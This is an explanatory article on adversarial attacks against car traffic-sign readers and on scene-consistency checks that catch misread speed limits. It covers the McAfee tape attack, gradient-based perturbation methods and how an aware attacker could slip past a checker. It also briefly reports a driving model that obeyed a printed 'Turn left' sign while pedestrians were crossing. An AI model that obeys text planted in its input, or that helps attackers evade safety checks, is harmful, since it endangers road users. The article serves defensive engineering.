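# Checking a neural network's speed decisions against the surrounding scene

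## Why a misread road sign matters and what the rest of the scene can tell

Many cars have a camera that reads speed limit signs. A neural network, a program that has learned its task from labelled examples, turns the picture into a number, which the car shows to the driver or uses to set its own speed. Someone who alters the sign can make the network output the wrong number, sometimes with a change too small for passing drivers to notice. One proposed safeguard, a scene check, compares the network's output with the rest of the view (houses, lanes, crossings, parked cars) and keeps the car from acting on a number that does not fit.

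*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. In it, the security company McAfee describes 18 months of work on a camera made by Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.) The researchers put four stickers on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85. They then removed stickers to see when the trick would fail. It still worked with a single strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

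The affected cars were a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X with Tesla's first hardware package, which used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. With cruise control on, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* overstates the result, because 50 mph is the difference between the true limit and the false one, and no car in McAfee's account gained that much speed. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera did not misread the taped sign, though McAfee calls its testing of that camera "very limited". The newest Teslas at the time no longer used Mobileye and did not seem to read signs at all. Tesla has since added sign reading, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the brands whose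 websites or manuals document sign reading by camera.

Fortune (2020) reported that McAfee itself did not regard the flaw as a serious risk to motorists. The test showed that one generation of camera had the weakness and that the error could make the car accelerate. It did not measure how often similar errors happen on public roads.

### From the sign to the accelerator

A car turns a road sign into a speed command in a few steps. A detector finds the part of each camera image that may contain a sign, and a classifier gives that part the most likely label from a fixed list, such as "speed limit 35" (some networks do both in one pass). The car stores the label and applies it after passing the sign. In the Teslas that McAfee tested, a function called Speed Assist held the limit. When the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever, cruise control took that limit as its set speed and accelerated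 the car to it. McAfee's account mentions no step that compared 85 with the road around the car.

Brief errors last because cars store the signs they read. Wang and colleagues showed signs to four production cars for one to three seconds, then hid them. Three of the cars still held the reading after 60 seconds and dropped it only when they drove past the spot where the sign had stood. An attacker who wants a car to detect a nonexistent sign therefore needs to succeed at only one moment during the approach.

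A false low limit is dangerous too, and a check that looks only for excessive speed would miss it. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a car that wrongly detects a 5 km/h limit on a motorway may brake hard enough for the vehicle behind to hit it. They used an image generator to make pictures that could pass for graffiti or advertising, and drove two production cars past them. In 97% of the runs, the cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign.

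### Adversarial examples

The tape is a crude adversarial example, an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a network get it wrong. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition. A classifier $f$ maps an image $x$ to a label. The attacker adds a small change $\varepsilon$ to obtain $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon$, and succeeds if $f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x)$.

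There are efficient ways to find $\varepsilon$. The simplest uses the network's loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label $y$:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0 \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's internal parameters. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon_0$ in that direction. Each shift may be invisible, but a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 values, and the effects add up. To get a particular wrong answer, such as 85, the attacker computes the loss for that answer and changes the pixels in the direction that lowers it.

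The formula requires access to the network's parameters, which carmakers do not publish. Attackers instead design the altered image to fool a network of their own, and it often fools the one in the car too. They don't have to tamper with the training data. In a well-known 2017 study, four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a vision system read it as a 45 mph limit, as Claims Journal (2020) recounts. Route Fifty's *What's wrong with this picture?* wrongly describes the study as if mislabelled pictures had been planted in the training data.

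A digital perturbation changes the image file after the camera takes the picture, so the attacker controls every pixel and the change can be too faint to see. A physical perturbation changes the object itself, which the camera then photographs from many distances and angles and in varying light, and faint noise rarely works under those conditions. Morgulis and colleagues therefore optimised their signs over thousands of random changes of perspective, size and brightness, but still needed fairly aggressive patterns. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen in front of a camera, kept the most reliable ones, printed a selection and drove a production car past them on a test track. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap.

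An attacker can use light instead of a sticker. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks* and similar work use infrared, which a camera may register but a person cannot see. In the digital simulations of *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), an infrared display over a German 30 km/h sign made networks misread it, in some cases as a different speed limit.

Not every sticker fools every car. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of published attack, sign and production car, and 28 had no effect. But those attacks aimed to hide a sign rather than change its number. Hiding a sign is harder when the car stores its readings, because the attack has to work throughout the approach.

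### Why the surroundings help

The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) made the case for a check in its subheading: "You'd hope it would know 85mph speed limits aren't exactly routine". Rarity alone is a poor test, because a car that distrusted 85 everywhere would be wrong on the few roads that have that limit. The surroundings allow a more specific test, since driveways, parked cars and a narrow carriageway are hard to reconcile with 85 mph, whatever the sign appears to read. Wang and colleagues note that American 25 mph signs usually stand in residential or school districts, so a limit also indicates what surroundings to expect.

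The surroundings also indicate what kind of sign is likely. Li, Zhu and colleagues observe in *Connecting the Dots* that a stop sign tends to come with a stop line, a zebra crossing and a street nameplate. If a network reports a speed limit sign alongside these, something is probably wrong. They offer this as an illustration, not a measured frequency, but it shows why checking the wider scene can expose a local alteration, since a sticker on the sign leaves the rest of the junction unchanged.

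Some errors are harder to detect from the surrounding scene. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign was the hardest attack to achieve, probably because the two signs look so different. Changing one speed limit to another was easier, and the surroundings are less useful for catching that error. In McAfee's laboratory tests, stickers made a classifier read 35 as 45, and either limit would be plausible on many streets.

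A driving system also needs a check that compares its proposed action with the scene and can stop that action, because perceiving the surroundings is not enough. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes work by Burbano and colleagues in which a driving model called DriveLM, shown a sign reading "Turn left", chose to turn while pedestrians were crossing, even though it recognised them.

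The names for the parts are simple. The primary model is the network whose output, such as a speed limit, needs checking. The checker is the component that does the checking, whether as an extra output of the same network or as a network of its own. The fallback is what the car does when the check fails, for example keeping the previous limit. (Maps offer another cross-check, and Mobileye pointed to them in its reply to McAfee.)

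Detecting a wrong output is easier than correcting it. If the checker judges from the scene that any limit between 20 and 45 mph is plausible, it can reject a reading of 85 but cannot recover the 35 on the sign. Correction needs a primary model that reads the altered sign properly, which some defences try to provide. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of four networks on photographs of a real 35 mph sign, taken from four distances with two paper bars stuck on it. The networks got 6 of the 16 readings right with ordinary training and 12 with a different training method. In the remaining four cases, a car would still have had a wrong number and no warning. A scene check could supply the warning if the wrong number were far enough from the right one.

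### Two attackers and three measures

How well a check performs depends on what the attacker was trying to do. Suppose a toy check estimates a suitable speed from the scene and raises an alarm when the sign reading differs from that estimate by more than 20 mph. On a residential street, the check estimates 30 mph.

An unaware attacker targets the primary model without accounting for the check. He gets it to read 85, which differs from the checker's estimate by 55, and the check flags the reading. An aware attacker knows about the check and tries to pass it too (papers usually call such attacks "adaptive"). He can settle for a reading of 45, which differs from the estimate by only 15. Or he can design a pattern that also raises the estimate to 70, so that 85 passes with the same difference of 15.

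An attacker can be unaware in this sense and still know a great deal. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who has the training data and all the parameters of the object detector, but the attacks in their experiments target only the detector and don't try to get past the checker, so the test is less severe than it sounds.

Most checkers output a suspicion score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean readings that it flags. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean readings score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.6, the check flags two of the three attacks (a detection rate of 67%) and none of the clean readings. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third attack and raises the detection rate to 100%,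 but the check now also flags one of the four clean readings, a false alarm rate of 25%.

ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean reading, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has twelve pairs of one attack and one clean reading. The attack scores higher in all but one, where the attack scores 0.4 and the clean reading 0.5, so the ROC-AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

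A high ROC-AUC can make a check look better than it is in practice, because it averages over all false alarm rates, including ones too high for any driver to accept. Li and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.989 on one large image collection for detecting simulated stickers that make a detector mistake one kind of object for another. In a separate test on 1,000 altered stop signs, their check caught 93% at a false alarm rate of 10%, but 54% at a rate of 0.1%. These rates are per region of an image, and each image has many regions, so the chance of at least one false alarm in an image is higher.

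Low false alarm rates matter because attacks are rare. Suppose a fleet of cars reads a million signs, ten of them altered. A check that detects 80% of altered signs and has a false alarm rate of 1% would catch eight attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If a car responds to an alarm by keeping the previous speed limit, each false alarm can make it ignore a real change of limit.

### What kinds of evidence exist

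Measurements on ordinary road images show how precisely the surroundings indicate the right speed. If the surroundings only narrow it to within 20 mph, a check that relies on them can't reliably catch a shift of 10 mph. Experiments on altered images, usually edited with software, measure detection and false alarm rates over many cases. Tests with printed signs, projected light and moving vehicles cover far fewer cases, but they can show whether those rates hold as distance, light and motion change.

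Almost all such figures describe an attacker who doesn't know about the check. Theory and attacks that researchers design against a specific check help show how much protection remains when the attacker does know. Tests of vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, examine whether a general-purpose model can act as the checker and do so quickly enough for a moving car. Observations of cars on the road show what manufacturers already do to cross-check a speed limit and how often the car still ends up with the wrong one.

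## How a scene check is built

The primary model first proposes a speed, $a$, such as the limit it read off a sign. The checker then uses the surroundings to assign a probability, $q(v \mid \text{scene})$, to each speed $v$ that the road might have. The system computes a surprise score, which is high when the checker assigned $a$ a low probability. The car adopts $a$ if the score is at or below a threshold and uses its fallback otherwise.

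One standard score is the negative logarithm of the probability:

$$S(a) = -\log q(a \mid \text{scene})$$

With natural logarithms, a speed that the checker considers certain scores 0, one with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.05 scores 3.0. The formula comes from information theory. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), a paper from the self-driving company Waymo, uses it to pick out surprising manoeuvres by other vehicles, such as a sudden cut-in. The probabilities come from a network that predicts where those vehicles will be a moment later. A scene check instead applies the formula to the car's own proposed speed.

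The other common score is the gap between the proposal and the checker's best estimate $\mu$, divided by the error $\sigma$ that the estimate usually has:

$$Z(a) = \frac{|a - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

This version suits a checker that outputs a single speed, or a primary model that proposes a target speed on a continuous scale, such as 31.4 mph, where the probability of any exact value is zero. A probability density could be used instead, but the score would then change with the unit of speed. The gap can mislead where the scene allows two very different answers. For example, if the checker splits nearly all its probability equally between 25 and 55 mph at the edge of a town, its average estimate is 40 mph, so a reading of 40 has a gap of zero. The logarithmic score would flag that reading because the checker gave 40 almost no probability.

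### One street, two false readings

On a street with a true limit of 35 mph, the checker might assign a probability of 0.25 to 25 mph, 0.60 to 35 mph, 0.14 to 45 mph and 0.01 to anything higher. Suppose the sign reader outputs 85 mph, as the camera did in McAfee's test. The probability of 85 is at most 0.01, so its surprise score is at least $-\log 0.01 = 4.6$. If the threshold is 3, the reading fails the check and the car does not adopt it.

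Suppose the attacker makes the sign read 45 instead. The score is $-\log 0.14 = 2.0$, which is below 3, so the car accepts a limit that is 10 mph too high. The gap score gives the same results. If "anything higher" counts as 55 mph, the checker's average is 34.1 mph with a spread of 6.5 mph, so 85 scores 7.8 and 45 scores 1.7.

Lowering the threshold to 1.9 would catch the false 45 but cause more false alarms. Suppose the checker's probabilities are accurate, so that 14% of all streets that look like this one do have a 45 mph limit. The false alarm rate on those lookalike streets is then the total probability of all the speeds the check rejects. That rate is 1% with the threshold at 3 and 15% at 1.9, because the lower threshold also rejects every genuine 45. No choice of threshold avoids this trade-off. The check can catch the false 45 without many false alarms only if the checker can tell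 35 mph streets from 45 mph streets, which depends on how accurately a scene predicts speed.

Taking more readings of the same sign doesn't help much. McAfee designed its stickers to work despite changes in angle, lighting and reflectivity, so a car that averages its readings over many camera frames would still misread the sign.

A neural network's probabilities are often too confident, so engineers set the threshold by experiment. They run the check on clean examples and choose a score that only a tolerable share of them exceed. Xu, Ju and Wagner did this in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) for a checker that decides whether a lane line found by another network is real. They set it to reject 5% of real lanes. When an attacker who ignored the checker added noise across the whole image, the checker missed more fake lanes at lower false alarm rates: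 3.6% at a false alarm rate of 5%, 7.5% at 2%, and 16% at 1%.

### Where the second opinion comes from

There are three main ways to build the checker. The first is an auxiliary head, an extra output that uses the features (intermediate numbers describing the image) that the primary model already computes. The second is a separate checker with its own network. The third is a separate checker that receives the image with the sign blanked out, so it must estimate the speed from everything else.

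| Design | Training labels | Computing cost | Failures it shares with the primary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary head | The speed limit or driven speed for each image, or a record of whether the primary model was right | A few small layers | Anything that distorts the shared features; camera faults; gaps in the training data |
| Separate checker | The speed limit or driven speed for each image | A second network | Camera faults; similar gaps in training data; an altered sign, if the checker has learned to read signs |
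| Separate checker, sign blanked out | The same, and the number on the hidden sign can serve as the label | A second network, plus the blanking | Camera faults; similar gaps in training data; mistakes in locating the sign |

A checker can learn from maps, which record the posted limit, or from recordings of human driving, which show how fast people drove. Posted limits are better for checking the sign reader, and driven speeds are better for checking the target speed. A checker that learns from driven speeds will give low estimates in a traffic jam, so it would flag a correct reading of a 65 mph sign.

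An auxiliary head can also learn to predict the primary model's mistakes without estimating a speed. To make the labels, engineers run the primary model on images with known answers and record where it goes wrong. *LFA* (2026) is an example for object detectors that combines features from several of the detector's layers. If the mistakes in the training data are all ordinary ones, such as errors in rain or at a distance, the head may not react to an adversarial example.

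*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) found little benefit in giving a monitor access to the primary model's internal features. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) had suggested a closely related idea, that monitors which watch only a model's input might improve with access to its internal activity. Advani and colleagues trained small networks to predict errors in two driving models, one that maps the lanes and one that plans the car's path. For the map model, a monitor that used internal features reached a ROC-AUC of 0.780, while one that used only the finished map reached 0.825. For the planner, a monitor that used 512 internal features reached 0.868, while one that used 24 numbers (the navigation command, the car's own motion and the planned path) reached 0.924. Adding the internal features to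 either of the better monitors produced no improvement distinguishable from chance.

The planner result is open to doubt because the error is the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, and the monitor is given the planned path. Advani and colleagues repeated the test with errors that depend on things hidden from the monitor, such as the position of other vehicles and the road edge, and again found no gain. But these were ordinary errors on clean data, in tasks other than reading signs. The result weakens the case for an auxiliary head as a better-informed checker, so its main attraction is that it needs little computation. The internal monitor for the map model has about 184,000 weights, far fewer than a network that processes images.

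A separate checker doesn't have to slow the system much, though. The one that Xu and colleagues built has three layers and takes about 3 milliseconds, which reduced their system's speed from 29.8 to 27 frames per second. It is fast because it only has to classify whether a straightened strip of image around each proposed lane shows a real lane. Training it required no examples of attacks. The researchers took real lanes from an existing labelled collection and made fake ones by drawing curves that start on a real lane and drift away from it. Because the checker needs only the lane's position, it works with any lane detector and engineers can update it independently. It ignores everything outside the strip, so it isn't a full scene check. A network that estimates a speed from houses, crossings and road width needs to process the whole image, which will take more computation, but it can run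 once per sign instead of once per frame.

A second network may make the same errors as the first, since an image that fools one network often fools another. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) states more generally that duplicate learned components remain open to correlated faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the overlap. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) compares a camera system's detections with those made at the same moment by a system based on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes a check that uses no second network. It takes the position, size and heading that a network has predicted for a vehicle, calculates the radar echoes that such a vehicle should produce, and measures how far they are from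 the echoes received. There are fewer ways to check a speed limit, because lidar can measure the width of a road and the distance to the nearest wall, but no physical formula turns those into a legal limit.

Blanking out the sign keeps the checker from relying on the same evidence as the primary model. If a separate checker trains on whole images with speed limits as labels, the easiest way to predict them is to read the signs. It will then do very well on clean images, but it may repeat the primary model's mistake on an altered sign. With the sign hidden, the checker has to use the surroundings, and an attacker who alters only the sign can't influence it. The labels also take little work to produce, because when the car reads a sign correctly, that reading can label the same image with the sign covered. Engineers have to cover everything else that shows the limit directly, including a matching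 sign on the other side of the road and numbers painted on the road surface.

Blanking out the sign makes the checker's estimate less certain, because some limits, such as 20 mph on a wide, straight road, have no visible cause other than the sign. The checker will give those limits a low probability and flag some correct readings. These errors result from making the estimate independent of the sign, but an estimate that always matched the sign would never catch a false one.

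### What the car does when the check fails

When a check fails, the car has no trustworthy speed limit but must still travel at some speed. Xu and colleagues leave the safest response to an alarm as an open question. The simplest response is to keep the previous limit, which often works. If the car in the example was already following a 25 or 35 mph limit when it read 85, it keeps following that limit.

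But the previous limit can be wrong too. If the car has just turned off a 55 mph road onto the 35 mph street, 55 would score at least 4.6, so the check would reject it just as it rejects 85. A better rule is to use the lower of the previous limit and the highest speed that passes the check, which here is 45. For the same reason, it makes sense to test the stored limit against the scene from time to time, even when no new sign has appeared. If an attacker has hidden a sign, the primary model proposes no speed for the check to reject, but the old limit will eventually be implausible for the scene.

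An implausibly high reading is easier to handle because refusing to speed up is nearly always safe. If the reading was correct, the driver loses a little time or presses the accelerator. An implausibly low reading is harder because both obeying and ignoring it can be dangerous. Obeying a false low limit on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, while ignoring a genuine one may take the car through roadworks or past an accident at full speed. Genuine temporary limits like these don't match the usual look of the road, so the car shouldn't simply discard a low reading. It can stop accelerating, slow gently, alert the driver, and look for a second sign, cones or braking traffic before it does more.

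The system also needs a rule for ending the fallback. With a single threshold of 3, a score hovering between 2.9 and 3.1 would keep switching the fallback on and off. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses two thresholds. For example, the fallback might start when the score rises above 3 and end only when it drops below 2. Setting a minimum duration for the fallback has a similar effect.

### The Simplex architecture

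Long before engineers put neural networks in cars, they faced the same problem of how to benefit from a complicated component that nobody can prove safe. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gave an influential answer in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, trusted one, and switches to the trusted one when the first might lead to danger. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

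Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose you have a slow sorting program that you have proved correct and a fast one that you haven't. The fast program rearranges the list, but a small verified component prevents it from adding, removing or changing any item, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, you use the slow program, so the system always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is. The Boeing 777's flight controls follow the same principle. The normal controller is new and complex, and the backup uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the backup can handle.

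Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to neural networks that control a small rover and a balancing pendulum. A safety monitor selects the active controller, and the network runs in a separate compartment of the same computer so that a fault or intrusion there can't reach the monitor or the trusted controller. In a car with a scene check, the primary model serves as the high-performance controller, the checker as the monitor, and the fallback as the trusted controller. The fallback can be much less capable than the primary model because, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only has to maintain or recover safety. A rule such as "don't speed up" is therefore an acceptable fallback, even though it can't read signs.

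Unlike the sorting check, which detects every wrong result, the scene check lets a false 45 through. Sha also requires that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple component or the software that switches between them. An auxiliary head doesn't meet that condition because it relies on features from the network it is supposed to check. A separate checker comes closer, but it is still a neural network, and nobody has proved its estimates correct.

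For physical systems, however, Sha has the monitor check only whether the system could still recover after carrying out a command, because the monitor often can't determine whether the command is correct. If the system could recover, the monitor accepts the command. By that standard, accepting 45 mph on a 35 mph street is tolerable as long as the car can still stop for a pedestrian, but accepting 85 mph is not. A scene check is better suited to this task than to catching every wrong speed limit.

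### Why most alarms will be false

How drastic the fallback may be depends on how many alarms are real, and that depends mostly on how rare attacks are. Let $p$ be the share of readings that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is a real attack:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Nobody knows what fraction $p$ of road sign readings are attacks. If it is one in a million, and the check has a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a million readings produce on average 0.99 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Roughly one alarm in 50,000 is then a real attack. A driver who passes 40 speed limit signs a day would get about two false alarms daily and meet an altered sign about once in 68 years.

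Even with a perfect detection rate, only one alarm in 50,000 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise that to about one in 1,000, and for half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in a million. Axelsson made the same calculation for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed that 20 records in a million belonged to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all of them would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He also cites research on industrial plants which suggests that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false, if not long before. Unlike Axelsson's operators, a driver at 60 mph can't investigate an alarm.

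Checking more often produces more false rejections. The lane checker of Xu and colleagues wrongly rejects about 5% of real lanes. With four lanes in view at 27 frames per second, that is more than five false rejections a second, although many will repeat the same mistake in successive frames.

The calculation slightly understates the check's value, because it counts every alarm without an attack as worthless. Sign readers also make ordinary errors, such as picking up a sign meant for an exit lane. Suppose one reading in 1,000 is wrong for such reasons and the check catches half of these errors. Then about one alarm in 100 is useful, and nearly all of the benefit comes from catching ordinary errors. Carmakers may well consider that a better reason to install a scene check than protection from attackers.

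Either way, the fallback has to be cheap. Let $B$ be the harm that the system prevents when it catches an attack, and $C$ the cost of one false alarm. Counting attacks alone, the check is worth having only if

$$\frac{B}{C} > \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,d} \approx 50{,}500$$

Not accelerating for a few hundred metres could meet that condition, because it delays the trip by only a few seconds and a caught attack might have led to a serious crash. Emergency braking could not, because each false alarm would risk a collision. If braking on a false alarm does a hundredth of the harm that a caught attack would have done, braking prevents more harm than it causes only if the false alarm rate is below about one in 10,000.

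False alarms can hurt performance a lot when the fallback is drastic. In simulator experiments reported in *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a monitor triggered emergency braking whenever the car was less than two seconds from a collision at current speeds. It raised so many false alarms that the car kept stopping and restarting until the simulator recorded it as stuck and the route timed out. The average driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, fell from 32.5 to 22.0. The penalty part of the score also got worse, so the car lost progress without driving more safely.

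A second monitor in the same experiments had a milder fallback, which was to hand control to a simple rule-based driver at 40% lower speed for at least a second. It never raised an alarm in the 96 logged test drives. But it also limited steering and throttle at all times, which cut short some evasive manoeuvres. For the version of the driving model that steered most sharply around hazards, the score fell from 40.5 to 35.7. An evaluation of a check should therefore include the effects of any precautions that always apply, even if the check never raises an alarm.

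One way to limit the disruption from false alarms is to match the response to the score. In the example, a score above 3 could stop the car from speeding up on its own and trigger a question to the driver, which would be tolerable even if it happened by mistake every day. Active braking would need a much higher threshold and agreement from a second source, such as a map or another sensor.

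## How well the right speed can be estimated from an image

The 35 mph street example used made-up probabilities, but how well a real check works depends on measured ones. Since 2016, several groups have trained models to estimate a speed from an image of a road, and the better models are off by 6 to 11 km/h on average. That is accurate enough to catch a jump from 50 to 120 km/h, but not one from 50 to 60 km/h.

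### Legal, appropriate and typical speed

The "right" speed for a road can mean the legal limit, the appropriate speed or the typical speed. The appropriate speed is what a careful driver would choose at that moment, given the traffic, the weather and the bends. The typical speed is what people drive on average. Traffic engineers usually measure it as the free-flow speed, which is the average speed without congestion or bad weather.

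The speed limit and the free-flow speed can differ widely. Song, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Estimation of Free-Flow Speeds*, studied 1.3 million road segments in Kentucky and found that on over half of them the free-flow speed was more than 10 mph below the limit. Many American states apply a default limit of 35 mph in towns and 55 mph in rural areas, so a winding lane may have a limit that hardly anyone reaches. On other roads people exceed the limit. For one straight, wide road with a 55 mph limit, their model predicted a free-flow speed of 67 mph.

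A sign reader's output should be compared with the legal limit, and a target speed with the appropriate speed. The typical speed is a poor substitute for the limit, because on half of Kentucky's roads it is at least 10 mph lower, so a correct reading would look too high. It could still serve as a rough ceiling on the target speed, since driving far faster than everyone else is dangerous regardless of the limit.

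### One careful driver in Madrid

The closest test of the idea is *ISA2* (2018), in which Herranz-Perdiguero and López-Sastre trained models to estimate the appropriate speed from a single camera image. (ISA stands for intelligent speed adaptation, a car function that finds the speed limit from cameras or maps and warns the driver or limits the car's speed.) They recorded five drives around Madrid, three in town and two on motorways, and labelled each of the 149,055 frames with the car's speed at that moment. The driver obeyed the speed limits and otherwise tried to drive at the speed he thought right for the traffic.

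The labels are one person's judgement, and another careful driver might have gone a little faster or slower in the same place. Successive frames look almost the same, so the data contain far fewer separate situations than frames. The models were trained on two town drives and one motorway drive, and tested on the other two drives. The town test included rain to see how well the models generalised.

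The study compared two ways to estimate speed from an image. In direct regression, a large image network (VGG-16 or ResNet-101) outputs the speed as a number. The alternative starts with semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. A program then measures how much of the image each label covers, overall or in each cell of a grid, and a much simpler regression estimates the speed from those measurements. The segmentation network was trained on Cityscapes, a separate collection of street images.

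The researchers trained each method twice, once as a joint model for all roads and once as separate models for town and motorway. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error in km/h, whether the estimate was too high or too low.

| Method | Town, joint | Motorway, joint | Town, separate | Motorway, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, VGG-16 | 12.58 | 11.57 | 11.86 | 12.48 |
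| Direct, ResNet-101 | 11.49 | 11.87 | 9.59 | 12.79 |
| Segmentation, linear regression | 9.15 | 15.78 | 6.02 | 9.54 |
| Segmentation, support vector regression | 10.69 | 16.76 | 8.14 | 9.23 |
| Segmentation, lasso regression | 8.74 | 18.13 | 6.67 | 8.72 |
| Segmentation, boosted trees | 9.78 | 13.86 | 8.81 | 7.76 |

The best results, 6.02 km/h in town and 7.76 km/h on the motorway, both come from separate models that use segmentation. (The paper's introduction promises an error below 6 km/h, which its tables just miss.)

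Judging these numbers requires knowing how well a model could do without seeing the image. The study reports no such baseline, but its published averages allow a rough estimate. The motorway training drive averaged 84.3 km/h, and the test drive averaged 95.1 km/h with a standard deviation of 12.8 km/h. If speeds are roughly normally distributed, a model that always answered 84.3 km/h would have an average error of about 14 km/h on the test drive. The same calculation gives about 12 km/h for the town drives, but it is less reliable because the car often stood still.

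Compared with the constant guess, the best models cut the error by about half in town and somewhat less on the motorway. Direct regression hardly beats the guess, and the joint lasso model does worse than it on the motorway. One likely reason is that a large network can memorise three training drives, whereas the segmentation network uses knowledge of streets learned from other data.

Separate models also require a way, such as a map, to identify whether the car is in town or on a motorway. Without one, the joint columns are the fairer guide, and no joint model does well on both kinds of road.

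Segmentation also makes a scene check harder to fool with an altered sign. The best town model used only the share of the whole image that each label covers. A road sign counts as an area of "traffic sign", whatever number is on it, so a strip of tape that turns a 3 into an 8 can hardly change the estimate. This gives much the same independence as blanking out the sign, without having to locate it first.

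### Where the Madrid models failed

On the motorway, the largest errors came when the driver slowed down for an exit. A picture of the road doesn't show where the driver intends to go, so the model kept estimating a motorway speed. In one published frame, it estimated 94 km/h while the car was travelling at 69 km/h. Once the car reached the smaller road, the estimate correctly dropped.

In town, the main difficulty was stationary traffic. The estimate fell as the car approached a queue, but not to zero, and in two published frames it was 11 and 12 km/h while the car stood still. At red lights, the best model's estimate reached zero. The direct networks did not lower their estimates even there, and early in the routes they were wrong by more than 30 km/h.

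An estimate that is too high makes a check against excessive speed too lenient. With the estimate at 94, a proposal to take the exit at 90 would pass. An estimate that is too low makes the check flag good proposals.

The labels also make these models unsuitable for checking a sign reader. The car averaged 19.6 km/h on the town test drive, stops included, so even a perfect model of this driver would often predict 20 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit.

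### Estimating limits from street level and from the air

Seff and Xiao (2016) had already estimated legal speed limits from street-level images in *Learning from Maps*. They wanted self-driving cars to be able to verify their detailed maps with a camera, which is similar in purpose to a scene check. They matched Google Street View images of the San Francisco Bay Area with speed limits from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. They trained the network on images west of a chosen line of longitude and tested it on images to the east.

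The network's average error was 6.8 mph (10.9 km/h), compared with 11.6 mph for two volunteers who looked at 1,000 of the test images. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because people rarely have to estimate the right speed for a road from a small still picture.

The network probably learned little from speed-limit signs. Each image was 227 pixels wide and covered 100 degrees, so a standard American sign, two feet wide and 20 metres ahead, would have been about three pixels across. The result therefore fairly indicates how well the speed limit can be estimated from the surroundings alone, at least by the small networks of 2016.

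In one published error, the network estimated 30 mph for a two-way road with one lane in each direction and a 50 mph limit. Seff and Xiao suggest that the limit may be too high and that cities could use such disagreements to find roads worth reviewing. In a car that checks its speed decisions against the scene, the same disagreement would raise a false alarm about a genuine sign.

Work on aerial images has mostly estimated free-flow speeds. Song and colleagues' model came within 5 mph of the true speed on 37.6% of test roads when it used only the image, 40.1% when it used only the road's posted limit, its class and whether the area was urban or rural, and 49.9% when it used the image and these facts together. A check on the sign reader can't use the combined model, because that model needs the posted limit, which the sign reader may have misread.

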